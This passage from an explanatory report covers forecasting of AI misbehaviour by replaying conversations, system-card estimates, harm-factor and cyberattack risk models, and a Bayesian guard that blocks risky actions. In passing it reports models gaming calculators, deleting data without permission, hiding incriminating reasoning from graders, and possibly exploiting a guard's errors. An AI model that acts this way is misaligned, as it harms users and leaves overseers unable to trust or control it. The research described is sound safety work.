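They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The original agent ran on GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 took over for the final turn. The simulator had access to the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services. It could also run harmless commands on the copied code instead of guessing their results.

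To measure realism, they showed a judge model the real and simulated versions of a turn and asked it to pick the real one. The judge picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, so with all the aids the judge did about as well as guessing.

That judge was based on GPT-5.4, and the team had spent eight rounds improving the judge and the simulator. A better judge might still find differences. More useful evidence is that GPT-5.4, when replayed with simulated tools, misbehaved at rates similar to those in real internal use.

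The simulator will probably be least accurate when the new model uses a tool in a way the old one didn't, because the original conversation contains no response to copy and the simulator has to predict how the tool would have responded.

### Public conversations instead of private logs

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum used to test Gumbel-tail forecasts. WildChat contains conversations that users had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share.

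The average error across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 was a factor of 2.44 using public conversations, compared with 1.75 using recent private ones. Estimates from the public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing. A developer with its own records would do better to use those.

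*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail on a slightly larger set of models. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the old conversations at about the same rate as in real use, so conversations don't have to be recent to reveal a new fault. But a range wide enough to cover 95% of the predictions had to allow for errors of about a factor of 11 in either direction. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with tools and long tasks. Two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

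Outside researchers also can't usually read a commercial model's full reasoning, which the graders use to detect deception. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, a kind of misbehaviour that depends on what the model believed.

Public conversations can also be used to compare companies' models. Sheahan and Carroll replayed 10,000 of them with 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, Anthropic's automated test for serious misalignment, and both methods ranked those models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll warn that both methods may mainly measure ordinary faults, such as made-up facts, rather than a tendency towards rare and serious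 ones. Another limitation is that the grader was an OpenAI model, although switching to a different OpenAI model hardly changed the ranking.

### Use in system cards

Developers publish a safety report called a system card with each major model. OpenAI included experimental estimates from representative conversations in its cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, then gave deployment simulation a larger role in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In that card, for example, OpenAI forecasts that graders would flag 8.6 of every 100,000 answers from GPT-5.6 Sol as harassment.

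To predict changes, OpenAI now simulates the old and new models on the same conversations and compares the results, so an error that affects both simulations equally cancels out. In the earlier experiment, the simulation of GPT-5.2 gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, when the actual rate was 56. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same proportion raises it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the actual 63.4. But this correction would have made other forecasts worse, and across the nine comparable categories it would have reduced the average error only from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.4.

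For GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison predicted 40% more disallowed sexual content and about 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI treated a change as significant at p < 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so about one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed. The replay of GPT-5.5's own conversations had a median error of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. The simulation found no calculator hacking, but the GPT-5.4 forecast makes that result less reassuring.

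OpenAI also acknowledges in the card that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. This undermines the method's fifth step and one of the main reasons to trust the forecasts. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks for later cards.

For coding agents, the simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI saw an increase of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model, which is a useful check but covers only use inside the company. The simulated tools were also less convincing than before, and the judge mistook them for real ones only 42% of the time.

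OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. But the grader relies on the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely to put incriminating information there, according to the same card. If the grader detected Astra's misbehaviour only 47% as often as Sol's, flags would fall by the same amount even if both models misbehaved equally often. Astra also did better on tests that record what the models did rather than what they wrote, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

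### What a replay leaves out

A replay of N conversations will usually miss failures that occur much less often than once in N conversations. For example, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. OpenAI says its experiments couldn't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, as in importance sampling, but they have not tested this.

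The ChatGPT experiments also excluded business accounts, Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who don't let OpenAI train on their data, and the API that other companies use to build products on the models. The forecasts provide little information about these uses, and people planning serious misuse may well prefer a temporary chat to one that OpenAI keeps for training.

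Users in a replay also can't react to the new model. Suppose someone asks the old model for help with a fraud, gets a refusal and leaves. If the new model agrees, the replay counts that one answer, but in real use the person might stay and ask for ten more. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts were for fairly common misbehaviour. Attackers who adapt to the new model's refusals would be harder to simulate.

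A more capable model also attracts new uses. People who found that the old model couldn't do a task have stopped asking, so their requests are missing from the recent conversations. A new ability may change the risk most for these requests. Williams and colleagues caution that their results, which come from successive models of one series, are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

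## From a probability to a decision

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much harm its outputs would do, and the probability of a harmful output is only one part of that. A model could write thousands of scam emails that nobody sends, or a single piece of malicious code that shuts down a hospital's computers.

### What comes between an output and harm

For deliberate misuse, a simple estimate of the harm a model adds in a year multiplies five factors.

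added harm = N × p × a × h × u

*N* is the number of requests for harmful help, *p* is the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to one of them, *a* is the chance that someone acts on the answer and succeeds, *h* is the average harm per success, and *u* is the share of that harm that would not have happened without the model.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar product but replaces u with the estimated yearly harm from each kind of attack with AI minus the estimated harm without it. It then multiplies this difference by an exposure factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for a model that anyone can use through an API and lower if only vetted customers can use it. It can exceed 1 if the developer publishes the parameters, because people can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. In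 that case, the rate of harmful outputs that the developer measured with the safeguards no longer applies.

Tests of outputs don't measure u, because a correct and dangerous answer may add nothing if the person could have found it in a library. Human uplift trials estimate u by comparing people who have access to a model with a control group who don't, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes. If 12% of the first group complete a task and 10% of the second do, the uplift is two percentage points. Detecting a difference that small at the usual statistical power would take about 3,800 people in each group.

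Such trials can take months, while new models come out much faster. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) therefore proposes predicting a new version's uplift from its benchmark scores and the results of earlier trials, and running new trials only as spot checks or when the prediction passes a set threshold. The prediction could fail, however, when a new model gains an ability that the older ones lacked.

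### An invented estimate

Suppose a developer wants to estimate the losses from scam messages written with its model. The table gives a central value and a 95% range for each factor.

| Factor | Central value | Range | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for scam messages per year (N) | 1 million | 330,000 to 3 million | 10% |
| Probability of a harmful answer (p) | 2% | 1% to 4% | 4% |
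| Chance that someone uses the answer and the scam works (a) | 1% | 0.1% to 10% | 46% |
| Loss per successful scam (h) | $2,000 | $500 to $8,000 | 17% |
| Share that would not have happened otherwise (u) | 10% | 2% to 50% | 23% |

Multiplying the central values gives $40,000 a year. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the 95% range for the result is about $1,300 to $1.2 million, a factor of 30 in either direction.

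Nearly half of the uncertainty comes from a, the chance that someone uses the answer successfully. Learning the exact value of a would narrow the range to a factor of 12. Learning the exact value of p, the probability of a harmful answer, would narrow it only to a factor of 28, so another million test prompts would hardly help. p matters more when the harmful output is very rare. If the estimate of p could be 50 times too high or too low, p would account for 58% of the uncertainty.

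The central value also understates the expected harm. With these ranges, the average loss is about $180,000, more than four times the central value, because the small chance of very large losses raises the average.

### Event chains from nuclear safety

Engineers have used probabilistic risk assessment for decades to deal with rare, severe failures. For a nuclear power plant, they list the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core, estimate the probability of each event given the earlier ones, and multiply these probabilities. The method became prominent during the Apollo programme.

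Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that probabilistic risk assessment doesn't transfer directly to AI. A power grid has generators and breakers with known failure rates, but nobody can divide a language model into parts like these. An AI system may also fail in a way its designers didn't anticipate.

In their version, assessors start from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and the tools it can use, and consider what hazards each could create. They then trace pathways from these aspects to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They place the likelihood and severity of each pathway in wide bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A workbook combines the results into a report card.

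When there are no failure records, bands show uncertainty that point estimates omit, but they widen quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If the probability of each of three steps is known only to within a tenfold range, the product could lie anywhere in a thousandfold range. A list of pathways, like any list of harms, also leaves out whatever nobody has thought of.

### Nine models of cyberattack

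The most detailed numbers come from *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project led by the AI risk management organisation SaferAI. It models the risk from nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts per attacker per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success.

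One risk model covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies by mid-level criminal groups. The researchers first estimated the yearly damage from attacks made without help from AI, as follows.

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million = about $102 million

The 6.4% success rate is also a product of estimated probabilities, one for each of the nine uncertain steps an attack has to pass. Each estimate is between 50% and 90%. If AI raised each probability by a tenth of its value, the success rate would more than double.

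Much of this rests on judgement, because criminals don't publish their failed attempts. The researchers estimated the number of attempts per group in three ways and got 150, 350 and 400, then settled on 200. To get 350, they assumed that about 10% of attempts succeed. Using the risk model's own success rate of 6.4% would give about 550.

The researchers then estimated how AI changes each factor. They asked experts how likely an attacker would be to complete a particular step using an AI system that can solve a particular benchmark task. They invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts gave estimates with ranges, discussed their disagreements and then revised their answers. Because this process was so demanding, the researchers used it only for the ransomware model. For the other eight, they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts and generate the estimates, and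 one human expert checked these for implausible values.

A program then drew values at random from the estimated ranges 100,000 times and multiplied them. These are the results for the ransomware model with the simulated experts.

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
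| A system that solves every benchmark task used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first range spans a factor of about 200. The researchers measure the effect of AI by comparing averages, which depend heavily on the upper end of the range. AI could therefore still add harm even though the range's most likely value almost equals the $102 million estimated without AI, which is a simple product of most likely values.

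The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the human experts' estimates of the total increase in risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts'. The human estimates had problems too. One expert gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they overlooked that figure, and another gave the same answer for easy and hard benchmark tasks.

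AI raised the estimated damage in seven of the nine risk models and lowered it in two. The simulated experts' rationale for the decreases was that current tools would hinder skilled attackers. But their ranges were also narrower than the original ones, which by itself lowers the average, so the decreases may be partly an artefact.

All nine models assume that attackers have unrestricted use of the AI. Murray and colleagues left out the effect of safeguards because determined people could still jailbreak leading models, but they suggest adding it as another factor. The probability of a harmful output would enter the calculation there. The right value is the attacker's chance of eventually succeeding, which repeated attempts can raise far above the success rate for a single request.

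### What developers publish

Published rates of harmful output mostly come from tests in which every request breaks the developer's rules. *Section 8*, a third-party summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a harmless-response rate of 97.84% on such requests, compared with about 99.2% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, so the harmful share rose from about 0.8% to about 2.2%. Anthropic also changes its tests between cards, and for this one it added a category for illegal and controlled substances, so readers can't safely compare figures from different cards.

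Some cards include a margin of error. For Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, Anthropic reported a rate of 98.76%, plus or minus 0.29 percentage points. These margins normally cover sampling noise but not the grader's mistakes.

The blogger thezvi reports in *GPT 5.5* that, on one test in OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.2 scored 97.1%, GPT-5.4 scored 99.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 96.3%. If the shortfall from 100% represents failures, the failure rate rose from 0.2% to 3.7% between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. But thezvi complains that OpenAI doesn't say exactly what it is measuring, and considers 99.8% too high for a realistic test.

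Because these requests all break the rules, the results can't be compared with rates in ordinary use, such as OpenAI's forecasts from deployment simulation. For deliberate attacks, testers sometimes report how many hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak, but that number is even harder to convert into p.

Developers cannot calculate a release decision from any of these rates. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic concludes that catastrophic risks from deploying the model "remain low given our current mitigations". "Low" might mean an annual probability of one in a hundred to one reader and one in a million to another.

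### Limits that are not probabilities

Developers' safety frameworks set thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards. In the versions that Anterola and colleagues compared in July 2026, no cyber threshold was a probability. OpenAI's thresholds described what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold came closest because it referred to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and expected harm includes a probability, but it gave no number. Anthropic had dropped its cyber category.

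Laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds define how severe the harm must be but don't limit how likely a developer may let it become.

Under the European Union's AI Act, codes of practice should cover ways of assessing systemic risks that take account of their severity and probability, according to a summary by the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers to assess the probability and severity of every systemic risk they identify, drawing on model evaluations and on models of how harm might unfold, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. But developers may express these estimates in words or numbers, and the Code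 sets no maximum probability, leaving them to define which risks are acceptable.

A regulator could in principle set a numerical limit, such as requiring a certificate that a model fails on less than 1% of prompts from a specified distribution. Anterola and colleagues would instead set limits on expected yearly harm. They give illustrative values for cyberattacks, most of which are their own assumptions, and conclude that the evidence on biological weapons is too limited to support any number.

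### Bounding the harm of each action

Another approach is to have a program check each answer or action before it takes effect, and block it if the probability of harm could exceed a limit. This doesn't require forecasting which prompts people will send. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proves bounds that such a program could use.

One approach is to imagine a committee whose members hold different theories of how the world works, one of which is true. Nobody knows which one, but if the most pessimistic member thinks an action is safe enough, it is. In practice, some far-fetched theory would always predict disaster, so the committee has to exclude theories that the evidence has made implausible.

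The program starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates it by Bayes' rule as data arrive. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on the committee if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. The true probability of harm is then at most the highest probability of harm that any remaining theory predicts. This holds at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as:

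α < δ × (prior probability of the true theory)

Here is an invented case with three theories that were equally probable before any data.

| Theory | Probability after the data | Probability of harm it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.1% |
| B | 25% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 40% |

For 95% confidence, α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. With α = 0.01, all three theories remain and the bound is 40%. With α = 0.1, the guarantee no longer holds. Theory C drops out and the bound falls to 1%, which is lower than the weighted average of the three predictions (2.3%).

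The 95% applies to the whole run, not to each action, so the chance of error doesn't build up as the system keeps working. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler result for data that are independent draws from one fixed distribution. With enough data, the program can use the one theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, which here is C. The theorem doesn't establish how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover an agent whose actions change what it sees next, because that agent's data aren't independent.

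The most demanding assumption is that the true theory is on the list from the start. If the list is long, the true theory's prior may be tiny. With a prior of one in a million, α would have to be below one in 20 million, and almost no theory would ever drop out. The program also needs data that carry information about harm and accurate probabilities for all the theories, which would take a lot of computation. If the records of harm are wrong, or the system tampers with them, a theory about what gets recorded can fit the data better than the true theory about what happens.

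The experiment used a simulated gambling machine that had ten options and exploded if a payout was too high. There were 1,024 possible theories, and each game lasted up to 25 choices. With a small α, the guard blocked nearly everything, so explosions were few but so were rewards. With a large α, it usually underestimated the risk of the most dangerous actions. With values in between, it did about as well as a guard that averaged the theories' predictions.

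A limit on the risk of each action can also permit a lot of harm in total. Even a guard that used the true theory allowed frequent explosions when the limit was 10% per action, because 25 actions at that risk have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit overcaution, how to turn a written description of harm into something a program can estimate, and how to correct for errors when a neural network approximates the probabilities. An agent might learn to exploit those errors. Their proposal outlines a safeguard, but developers could not install it today.

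### The dispute over false precision

Critics of numerical estimates can point out that the $102 million figure looks like a measurement but depends on guesses about how many criminals there are and how hard they work. Quoting it without the range gives a false impression of how much is known. The range covers only uncertainty about the factors in the risk model. Murray and colleagues didn't model how defenders would respond to AI, and their method can't cover entirely new kinds of attack. They advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

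There is also no agreed way to check such a number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate general-purpose systems and that the science has no stable consensus. A developer that wants to release a model could choose the assumptions that give a reassuring answer.

A decision made without numbers relies on the same guesses as one made with them, but nobody can see them. Suppose a release would bring $50 million in benefits, and the developer fears an accident that would cost $1 billion. Judged by expected value, releasing the model makes sense only if the probability of the accident is below 5%. A developer that releases it after calling the risk "low" has in effect assumed that the probability is below 5%, without having to defend that figure. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers also lets experts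 find exactly where they disagree. Two people who both call a risk "moderate" may not discover that their estimates differ by a factor of 100.

The reply is a good reason to write the guesses down, but it doesn't make them accurate. How accurate they need to be depends on where the limit lies. In the scam example, the range ran from $1,300 to $1.2 million a year. If the developer would accept up to $10 million, even large errors in the factors would probably not change the decision. If it would accept only $100,000, the limit falls inside the range, and the developer would learn more by finding out how often the scams work than by sampling more answers.
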